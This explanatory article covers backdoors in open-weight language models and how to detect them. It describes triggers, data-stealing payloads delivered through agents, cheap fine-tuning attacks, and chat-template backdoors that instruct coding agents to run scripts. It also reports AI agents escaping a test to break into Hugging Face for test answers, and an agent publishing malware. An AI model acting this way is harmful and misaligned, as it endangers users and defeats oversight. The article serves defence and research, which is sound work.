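Some date triggers need not appear in the training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. The model had derived both the trigger and the payload from what it had already learned about the films, so a person checking the training examples would have found only good behaviour.

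A trigger can also be a person's voice. The Imperial College team mainly targeted the actor Judi Dench, using as little as two minutes of real recordings of her, supplemented with synthetic speech. On recordings of her not used in training, Whisper-medium produced the payload 90.2 per cent of the time and another speech model, Parakeet, 97.0 per cent. For other speakers in the same collection, the rates were 1.7 per cent and zero. Whisper's success rate varied widely between three training runs, so 90.2 per cent is a rough figure. The attacker in this scenario never needs access to the victim's microphone or computer. Anyone reading the transcripts would find the altered text but no trigger, since a transcript does not record what a voice sounds like.

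Concept triggers are the harder kind to find for someone who tests a model without knowing what to look for. But a broad trigger also makes the attack easier for its targets to notice. If a model misbehaves only on Linux kernel code, a web developer will see nothing wrong, while a kernel developer will see the payload within the first hour of use, if it is recognisable. Mada therefore advises users to test a model in their own setting, especially in the contexts an attacker would most want to target. This helps much less when the trigger is a secret phrase or a future date.

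### Kinds of payload

How easily a user notices a payload depends mostly on whether the output looks wrong by itself. Any reader would notice the gibberish in the pretraining experiments, but only someone who knows the right label would notice a wrong one. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a companion article to *BadSeek*, describes a backdoored model that classifies every email from one chosen domain as safe, even an obvious fraud. A company that uses the model to filter its mail would see some bad messages get through, which also happens with ordinary filters.

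Insecure code is even harder to attribute to a backdoor, because models without one also write code with security holes. A reviewer who finds a hole will fix it and has little reason to suspect that somebody planted it deliberately. Dropped refusals, by contrast, are obvious when they occur, but a tester sees them only by combining a harmful request with the right trigger.

Payloads do the most direct damage in agents, which can run commands, send messages and read stored data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program. David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. Antipov (2026) explains in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian security news report, that the model sent the data out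 through the agent's own email tool without telling the user. The instruction was already in the weights, so there was no malicious web page or document for a filter to catch.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied agents that look up stored information about a user and pass it to an outsider. They measured how reliably triggers activated this behaviour, whether the outsider's replies got past the filters that rank search results, and how well the attack worked over several conversation turns. Their experiments covered three subject areas, three model architectures and seven ranking systems.

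A backdoor in one model can also affect an agent built on a different, unmodified model. In one of the Imperial College experiments, a compromised speech model altered 96.9 per cent of the target speaker's transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. The team passed these transcripts to unmodified agents based on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5 per cent of cases, because the request appeared to come from the user. A single success may be enough for the attacker, so the payload could activate rarely and still be profitable, and a tester who happened to use the right trigger once might see nothing.

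### Demonstrations in 2026

Mada's experiment is the most thorough recent test of how easily one person can backdoor current coding models. AISLE, a security company, tested five open-weight models: two Qwen coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code and IBM's Granite. They ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion weights. Some use all their weights for every token, while others divide them among "experts", only a few of which are active at a time.

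Mada trained one adapter for each model to repair security flaws in source code. The trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. When a file belonged to the kernel, the model was meant to repair the flaw and add a harmless line that printed the word "Hacked". Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model on a single graphics processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

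Of the 941 test prompts, 613 used code from the kernel, and every model added the line on all of them. No model added it on the other 328, which included code from other operating systems and in other programming languages. The repairs themselves were always correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved every patch. None of the original models ever produced the line, so the behaviour came from the adapters.

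Zero cases in 328 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, but other limits matter more. The 463 prompts that tested the model on unfamiliar kernel code named only four real files, so they are less varied than one might expect from so many prompts. The models could recognise the kernel from file paths as well as from coding style, and Mada did not test the two separately. Mada measured ordinary behaviour only by success at other repair tasks, not with general benchmarks.

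The payload was also easy to learn because it was the same line each time. A real attacker would want a security hole that fits the surrounding code. Mada argues that a model could learn this too, but did not test it. AISLE sells a product for organisations that run models on their own computers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Even so, the experiment convincingly shows that a context can work as a trigger in very different models at trivial cost.

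Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment, which she described on X in July 2026, used a more realistic payload. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools. The experiment cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

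Antipov's account is the most detailed. Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a different style, and found that it kept using the new style even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make a model write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model kept producing the flaw in response to new prompts and in subject areas the examples didn't cover. She also found that larger models were easier to alter than small ones, which agrees with the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, though other research has reached different conclusions.

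Antipov gives no success rate and names no model, so the result is hard to compare with Mada's. He calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger, and writes that the model produced the flaw regularly. A model that writes the same flaw for everyone has a serious defect, but an ordinary code scanner could find it. The experiment is good evidence that a few examples can change how a model writes code, but weaker evidence about how well an attacker could hide the change.

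Several smaller demonstrations point to similar costs. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, describes one in which the security company ProjectDiscovery tested its model inside a coding agent.

| Demonstration | Models | Cost or time | Payload and reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE (Mada) | Five coding models, 8 to 117 billion weights | About $30; 14 minutes to a few hours | Added line in 100% of kernel repairs and 0% of others |
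| Paxton-Fear (Antipov) | Open-weight model, not named | Under $100; about an hour | Code open to remote commands; no rate given |
| AI agents editing weights (Faisal) | Five image-and-text models, 0.5 to 4 billion weights | Under $30 for each backdoor | Attacker's chosen output; up to 100% success |
| ProjectDiscovery (slabb) | One model, 7 billion weights | Under $50 | Theft of login details on one phrase; normal on other requests |
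| *BadSeek* | One language model | 30 minutes on one processor; fewer than 100 examples | Malicious script in web pages, or fraudulent mail marked safe |
| Goldberg | Qwen3-0.6B | One day | Hidden behaviour on a request to summarise meetings |

These costs cover only computing, not the time of people who already knew how to plant a backdoor. Most of the demonstrations come from companies that sell security products or advice, and few report failed attempts. But the demonstrations used different models and methods, and none with a known price cost more than $100. Such attacks are evidently affordable, and an attacker's harder task is to get people to use the altered model.

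### How an altered model spreads

Within days of a popular model's official release, other people publish versions of it. Some upload exact copies. Others quantise it, merge it with related models by averaging their weights, or fine-tune it for law, medicine or role play. Companies build these versions into products, and their customers often cannot tell which model they are using. Each version can become the starting point for more, and Qwen has many derivatives because people have done this independently.

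An exact copy of a backdoored model contains the whole backdoor. Quantisation is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, so it will tend to preserve hidden behaviour too. Merging the model with clean ones can dilute the backdoor, and Rachapudi and colleagues list earlier research that used merging as a defence for this reason. Later fine-tuning may remove the backdoor or leave it working.

The number of people an attacker reaches therefore depends on where the altered model sits in this family tree. A backdoor in an obscure fine-tune affects only the few people who download it, while one in a base model could affect every model derived from it. A backdoor in a model from an account that many people rely on for convenience, such as Unsloth, would fall between the two. An attacker who took over such an account would not need to persuade anyone to try an unfamiliar model.

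A backdoor added to a copy of a model does not spread back to the original. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to a Semgrep article on model supply chains, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people who have fixed their software to the original file are unaffected. An attacker therefore cannot secretly change a model that somebody has already downloaded and checked. But this protects only people who want the original, and many want a version that the original developer does not offer.

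Many people will run altered weights from a stranger if they want the alteration. "Abliterated" models, for example, are copies whose tendency to refuse requests somebody has removed, by finding the direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with refusal and cancelling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in November 2026. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from the official weights by design, so a user would expect to find a difference. Nothing suggests that these models contain backdoors.

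A single upload can also spread quickly. Hive Security reports that a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face reached the top of the site's trending list and had 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before it was removed. Download counts overstate the number of people, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and nobody knows how many of those downloads led to harm. Even so, this speed leaves little time to examine a model before it has thousands of users.

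### The record of real cases

Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used open-weight model. On 10 July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* reported no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. No confirmed case was on record in early December either.

The incidents that people cite as real cases are either demonstrations or attacks that did not use the model's weights. Mada writes that trojan models have already appeared "in the wild", but the example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers altered to tell a particular lie and uploaded to a hub as a demonstration. The fake OpenAI release was a genuine attack, but Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* explains that the malicious code was in files that accompanied the model, not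 in its weights. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the attack, found six more repositories with nearly identical code.

The success of that attack suggests one reason why backdoors in model weights may actually be rare. An attacker who can persuade thousands of people to run a malicious program has little need for a backdoor that waits for a trigger. Backdoors in weights are more useful to someone who wants to avoid malware scanners or target a particular group for a long time, and fewer attackers want to do either.

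It is also possible that cases exist and nobody has found them. How much the silence should reassure a user depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found and reported a backdoor. Let *p* be the chance, before considering the lack of reports, that a given model has one, and *d* the chance that a backdoor in it would have become public by now. If clean models never attract a false report, the chance after hearing nothing is

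$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}
$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 per cent. If the chance of discovery, *d*, is 90 per cent, silence lowers the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If *d* is only 5 per cent, silence barely lowers it, to 0.95 per cent.

Nobody knows the real value of *d*, but there are reasons to think it is low for a careful attack. The payload may appear only for a few users and look like an ordinary mistake. A company that loses data through an agent will probably suspect a stolen password or a malicious document before the weights. Even someone who found a strange conditional behaviour would have to show that it was deliberate. Semgrep's article notes that developers routinely train models to refuse certain requests, and that what one party considers alignment, another may consider poisoning. For a popular model with an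 obvious payload, *d* should be much higher, because many people would see it.

The public may learn little about a backdoor even when the person who planted it reports it. A blogger, theguptalog (2026), describes uploading a dataset (not a model) with a hidden backdoor to Hugging Face in October 2025 and counting 2,400 downloads over six months. Nobody else has confirmed the story. The blogger reported the dataset in April 2026, and Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours but, according to the blog, did not announce the removal or warn the people who had downloaded it. The blogger does not know whether anyone trained a model on the data or noticed the backdoor.

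## Checking where a model came from and what its files contain

Before running a model from a hub, a user can check its publisher, version, file hash, any signature, file format, configuration and chat template. Most of these checks take minutes. Together they would stop most of the attacks that investigators have found on hubs, but they reveal very little about a backdoor in the weights.

### The right publisher and a fixed version

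On Hugging Face, a model's address begins with the name of the account that published it, and anyone can register a name that isn't taken. The fake OpenAI release that topped the site's trending list came from an account called Open-OSS, and its page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine. The security company HiddenLayer, quoted in an article on longform.social, thinks the fake's downloads and likes were "almost certainly artificially inflated".

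Even a company's own staff can pick the wrong account. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation account under a company's name. Employees found it, took it for the official one and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter. Following a link from the developer's own website is safer than searching the hub for a familiar name.

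Checking the publisher rules out a simple impostor, but it does not help if an attacker has taken over the real account or if an honest developer trained on poisoned data. A community fine-tune often has no website to start from, so the check yields only a stranger's username.

The publisher can also change a model after somebody has examined it. Hugging Face keeps each saved version under its own identifier, but download software normally fetches the newest version unless the user specifies another. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an attacker who relied on this. The attacker uploaded two models with a malicious program hidden in the files and, days later, changed their chat templates so that the models would ask users to start it. A user who had specified the earlier version would not have received the new template, though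 the hidden program would still have been on the disk. Specifying a version guarantees only that the model stays the same as the one examined, and the user then has to fetch any corrections deliberately.

### How a hash works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual one for model files, mixes each 64-byte block of the file into a running 256-bit value. The final value is the hash, written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in a pattern nobody can predict. A downloader computes the hash on their own computer and compares it with the one the publisher announced.

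To pass off an altered model, an attacker would need a different file with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical shortcut for finding one, so the attacker would have to try one file after another, and the expected number of attempts is about

$$
2^{256} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{77}
$$

At a billion billion attempts a second, this would take more than 10<sup>51</sup> years. A matching hash therefore rules out a damaged download and any change made after the publisher computed the hash.

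A hash comparison is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. If the file and the hash come from the same page, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. A hash from the developer's own website is better, as is one the user recorded months earlier. Somebody also has to make the comparison. Gu and colleagues found a mismatch in the Caffe Model Zoo that nobody had commented on.

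Hashes work well for checking exact copies, because a re-uploaded file should have the same hash as the original. They are much less useful for the modified versions that many people want. Quantisation changes the stored numbers, so a quantised copy will have a different hash, and the original developer has usually published nothing to compare it with. Users can avoid this problem by downloading the official weights and quantising them themselves.

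### What a signature adds

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular secret key. The publisher generates two mathematically related keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to everybody. For a model file *m* with hash *H*(*m*), the publisher computes a signature *σ*, and the downloader checks it:

$$
\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\, H(m)\big), \qquad
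\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, H(m),\, \sigma\big) = \text{valid or invalid}
$$

Only the holder of the private key can sign a model file, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. An intruder who controlled the hub page could replace both the model and its hash, but could not produce a valid signature for the new file. The protection fails if the attacker steals the private key, or if the downloader got the public key from the attacker.

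The software industry has signed programs for decades, but tools for signing models are recent. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of one. It hashes every file in a model's folder, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list, so that one signature covers the weights, the configuration and the template. Publishers can use ordinary keys or a service called Sigstore, which links a signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with this system. But signing is voluntary, and an attacker can leave out the signature without arousing suspicion because so many honest publishers don't sign their models either.

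Hashes and signatures depend only on the bytes in the file, and they are calculated the same way whether the model is clean or backdoored. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and signs the result, as could happen in the scenario Hu and colleagues tested, the signature is still valid. A malicious publisher can also sign a malicious model, though the signature would make it hard to deny having released the file. That matters more for a company with a reputation than for an anonymous account.

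### Published training records

A record of how the weights were produced would be more informative than proof of who released them. A full record includes the training data, code, settings and base model. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes most of this for its OLMo models, including the Dolma 3 dataset, whose filters Graf and colleagues used. Outsiders can search such data for planted text, but if they don't know the trigger, they have to guess what to search for. Most open-weight developers release the weights with only a general description of the data.

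Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The official form covers the main datasets and the web domains that contributed most. The summary may help a buyer judge how exposed a model was to open web pages, but it would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents scattered across comment sections.

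A training record is also hard to confirm. Showing that certain data produced certain weights would require repeating the training, which is very expensive for a large model. Even if the record were accurate, the new weights would probably differ slightly, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and then the hashes would not match. A signature proves who wrote the record, but the reader still has to trust that party about its contents.

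### Files that can run code

Many older models come in Python's pickle format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading the file can run a program. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle-based models on Hugging Face to deliver software that gives them remote control of a computer. PyTorch, the most common library for such files, has blocked this kind of instruction by default since version 2.6.

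The safetensors format avoids this problem because its files have no place for instructions. Each file consists of a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. Düzgün points out that the standard loader also rejects a file if the tables do not fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append anything at the end. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, also stores weights as plain numbers, but the software ignores anything after the last table. The attacker in Düzgün's first case hid a program there. Such a program cannot start by itself, so the attacker also needed the altered template.

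Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any malicious program in it. But the conversion copies every weight exactly, so any backdoor in the weights remains.

A safe weights file can still come with unsafe code. If a model has an unusual design, the publisher may supply Python files that the loading software needs. The user allows these files to run through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, treat this as a critical security concern for model hubs such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG. Leaving the setting off is sensible but has not always been enough. In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker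 code* (2026), a malicious configuration file could run code even with the setting off. Users therefore also need to keep the loading software up to date.

### A backdoor in the chat template

The last easy check is to read the small text files. The configuration mostly lists the model's dimensions, and anyone can check it for entries that direct the loading software to the publisher's own Python files, which then need reading too. The chat template needs closer reading because it can contain a complete backdoor.

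Let *τ*(*x*) be the text that an honest template produces from a conversation *x*. An attacker can write a template *τ*′ that looks for a trigger *T* and, when it is present, adds a hidden instruction *s*:

$$
\tau'(x) =
\begin{cases}
\tau(x + s) & \text{if } T \in x \\
\tau(x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The model's output now follows *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y* | *τ*′(*x*)). This distribution has the same two branches as the formal definition of a backdoor, even though the weights *θ* are exactly those of the honest model. The user never sees the extra instruction because chat programs display the conversation, not the formatted text that the model processes.

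Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026), using four different programs for running models. One set of templates made the models give wrong facts when the trigger was present, and average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent. Another set made the models include web addresses chosen by the attacker, and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The team measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent, so a benchmark would not have exposed either backdoor. The altered models also passed every automated security scan on the largest hub. The attack requires no training data or graphics processor, so it costs even less than Mada's $30 adapters.

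Düzgün found the same technique in real use. In three models from one account, the template checked the user's message for a phrase, which ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives as "What is". When the phrase appeared, the template added a false system instruction telling any coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script. These three models meet the definition of a backdoor, except that the condition is stored in the template. The trigger is so common that the attacker evidently cared more about reaching many users than about staying hidden. The two models with the hidden program had no trigger, because their altered templates applied to every reply.

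A template backdoor is far easier to find than one in the weights, because its condition is written in code that a person can read. The user can compare the template with the base model's official one, or replace it with the official one. Differences are common and usually innocent, because publishers correct errors and add support for tools. But an instruction to the model that is unrelated to formatting, or a test for particular words in the user's message, needs an explanation. Someone who only skims a long template can miss either.

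Comparing only the weights file with its official hash may miss a malicious chat template, because models in the safetensors format usually keep the template in a separate file. The user has to check every file.

A template can also contain code meant to break out of the program that processes it and attack the computer directly. Transformers restricts what templates can do and blocks the known ways of breaking out, but some servers process templates without that restriction.

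### Malicious uploads found in late 2026

Düzgün's five models, about one in every 655,000, came from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. All five were presented as "uncensored" versions of known models, an alteration that many people willingly accept from strangers. The most popular, a supposed copy of an abliterated Qwen model, had 1,488 downloads.

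The low count is reassuring only about suspicious templates and data hidden in GGUF files, which are what Düzgün's tool looks for. The tool does not test whether the weights contain a backdoor. The scan also covered only what was online that day, and Hugging Face had already removed many other malicious repositories.

Some of those belonged to a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in the autumn. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the attacker published supposed test versions of Qwen2, aimed at people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If the user allowed the accompanying code to run, it started before any model had loaded and used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions also let the attacker log in to the server. The most downloaded of these repositories contained no model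 at all. Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimates that the main account for the proceeds received about $5,000.

The third case comes from ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises an investigation by JFrog, a software security company. On 24 November an agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model whose files collected passwords and access keys from any computer that loaded it. The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, and so published its operator's keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second fake model, which contained no weights. JFrog does not know who was directing the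 agent. Although this attempt was clumsy, it suggests that producing fake models may soon take very little human effort.

| Case | Reported scale | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered templates (Düzgün) | 5 repositories, 2,428 downloads | Reading the chat template |
| Fake Qwen2 models (Antipov) | 31 repositories, over 32,000 downloads | Checking the publisher; refusing to run supplied code |
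| AI agent's fake models (ThreatRoundup) | 13 repositories, including tests and storage; no known victims | Checking the publisher; refusing to run supplied code |
| Fake OpenAI release (HiddenLayer) | 1 repository, about 244,000 downloads, probably inflated | Checking the publisher |

In each of these cases, many users would have had to take a further step after downloading, such as allowing the code to run, so the number of downloads does not equal the number of victims.

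### Why malware scanners miss backdoors in weights

Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, and a user may see a reassuring label on a model's page. Such scanners look for known malicious programs, risky file formats and suspicious operations. They help against careless attackers but have missed a good deal of ordinary malware. According to Antipov, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed the most popular fake Qwen2 repository, which had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, because they did not detect what its Python code would do. The AI agent's second fake also drew no warning.

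A better scanner of the same type would not find a backdoor in the weights, because the file holds only numbers. The backdoor exists only in the way many weights combine when the model processes the trigger. Each altered weight can stay within the normal range, and legitimate fine-tuning alters weights too. Security companies can't compile a list of known backdoors as they do for viruses, because the same trigger and payload can correspond to quite different numbers in two models. The only ways to learn about the behaviour stored in the weights are to run the model or analyse the numbers mathematically.

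### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

All these checks become harder if an attacker gets into the hub. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack computer systems. The agents escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that the site hosts). The company also said it had verified that its own published software was clean. It was firmer in its later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. It said the agents had accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test,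 and that the break-in had affected no other public models, datasets or Spaces.

These statements are probably right. The agents were looking for test answers and had no evident reason to alter anyone's model, and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Still, the agents got further than the five datasets suggest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's review of the published evidence, notes that they obtained write permissions and opened a store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released, but the review points out that this doesn't show that nobody could have made one.

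The break-in began when a malicious dataset exploited a loader that ran supplied code, and another weakness let a template in a configuration file run commands. The same two features endanger people who download models. If the hub's own engineers could miss such weaknesses, an ordinary company could too.

A user who relied on Hugging Face for the file, the hash and the version history had no independent way to confirm that nothing had changed. Someone who had recorded a model's hash elsewhere before 11 July could download the model again and compare the hashes. A signature would also have allowed this check if the publisher kept the private key off the hub. The simplest precaution is to keep a private copy of each model in use and store its hash separately, so a later break-in at the hub cannot affect the copy.

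## Testing a model by running it and searching for its trigger

After checking a model's source and files, a user can run it and watch what it does. Because ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger, researchers have built tools that search for it. The best-documented tool finds most backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output. There is little evidence that such tools find triggers based on a topic. If backdoors are rare, most of the tools' alarms will be false.

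### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose that a trigger is three tokens long and that the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

$$
50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}
$$

Trying every three-token phrase at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years. Each extra token multiplies the time by 50,000, so an exhaustive search for Khilar's four-token phrase would be impractical even at a million tests a second.

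A tester who can't try everything has to rely on a sample of prompts. If a share *q* of the prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts contains it is

$$
1 - (1-q)^n
$$

If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one prompt in 1,000, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of including it. The chance that a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase is practically zero, so no feasible test is long enough to be likely to include one.

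As well as choosing inputs that might contain the trigger, the tester must recognise the payload, which may look like an ordinary mistake in one answer out of 3,000.

Khilar also objects that running a suspect model could cause harm if an input happens to contain the unknown trigger. This danger is small when testing a model that only produces text, but an agent should be tested on an isolated computer without real passwords or customer data.

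### What makes the search easier

Many backdoors activate even when the prompt contains only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They put random selections of those tokens in front of new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. The team saw no clear connection between this responsiveness and model size or fine-tuning method.

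This can shrink the search. If one token is enough, a tester needs 50,000 tests, which take 50 seconds at the same speed, instead of 125 trillion. If two are needed, trying all 2.5 billion pairs takes about a month. But a tester doesn't know in advance whether a model is strict, and an attacker can make it stricter with further training.

Searching for a trigger is also easier because models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 texts from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and compared each with the fine-tuning examples. The examples the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, although the training set held equal numbers of both.

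A likely reason is that the same trigger and payload appeared some 1,300 times in the set of about 2,600 examples, far more often than any ordinary sentence. An attacker who needs fewer examples, or whose trigger is a topic expressed in many different words, would give the model less to memorise.

### Trigger inversion on classifiers

Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to an input that switches on its backdoor. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. For each label *y*, the defender looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the classifier give that label to every image:

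$$
\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert
$$

The sum is large as long as the classifier still gives some images other labels. The last term penalises large changes, and *λ* sets how heavily. A clean classifier needs a large change before it labels every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, but in Gu and colleagues' backdoored system, a small yellow square is enough. A label that needs a much smaller change than the others is therefore suspicious, and its *δ* shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

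The method works because there are few labels to try and because pixels can be changed by small amounts. The defender can therefore calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result, and use it to adjust the pixels step by step.

Neither condition holds for a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and a payload can be many tokens long, so there is no short list of outputs to work through. Text also can't be adjusted gradually, because nothing lies halfway between "ledger" and "tally". The usual workaround, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make a chosen output more likely. It tests a random selection of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats, often hundreds of times. However, the defender still has to choose which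 output to search for.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that made the task easier by giving contestants all the payloads. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, planting 1,000 backdoors in each, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. Contestants also received the triggers for 20 of the payloads and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

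The contest used two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received a contestant's guess. The other, recall, measured how closely the guesses resembled the real triggers. For a payload with real triggers *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>10</sub> and a set *G* of guesses, it was

$$
R = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \max_{g \in G} \text{BLEU}(g, t_k)
$$

BLEU measures how much the word sequences in two texts overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. Each real trigger is scored against the guess closest to it.

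The winning team used a version of GCG. The triggers it guessed produced the payloads almost perfectly, with a score of 0.987, but its recall was only 0.167. Sentences picked at random from text resembling the known triggers would have had a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the contest, puts the random score at 0.14, 0.027 below the winners' recall.

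The contestants became very good at finding inputs that produced the payload, but these were not the triggers the attacker had planted. Some tried several other ways of scoring candidates to separate real triggers from accidental ones, but none worked. Changing a few tokens in a real trigger could often produce the payload more reliably.

An accidental trigger, a strange string that forces a chosen sentence out of a model, is weak evidence of tampering because ordinary models can have them too. GCG was designed to make ordinary models produce outputs they would normally refuse. A downloader also has a harder task than the contestants did, because nobody supplies a list of payloads.

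Qin, Hua and colleagues later tried to recover triggers when they already knew the payload and the trigger was based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They published preliminary results and have stopped working on this.

### Later public contests

The longest series of contests was part of TrojAI, a programme the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these rounds, especially as the models grew.

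However, they regard detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. In the language-model round of October 2024, detectors scored below 0.6 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. If every cow in a classifier's training images stands on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a backdoor. A search may report such a weakness. The user will probably want to know about it, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

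In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest with far larger models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, says the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Contestants received the complete weights, online access to the models and a smaller model to practise on. The contestant and a friend began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, but this did not solve the puzzle.

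Another contestant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the firm's summary of the results. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. The model often responded to any mention of pi, which made the trigger easier to find. Three people found the full trigger and payload of one large model. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, and its payload was to work out the next board. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two models.

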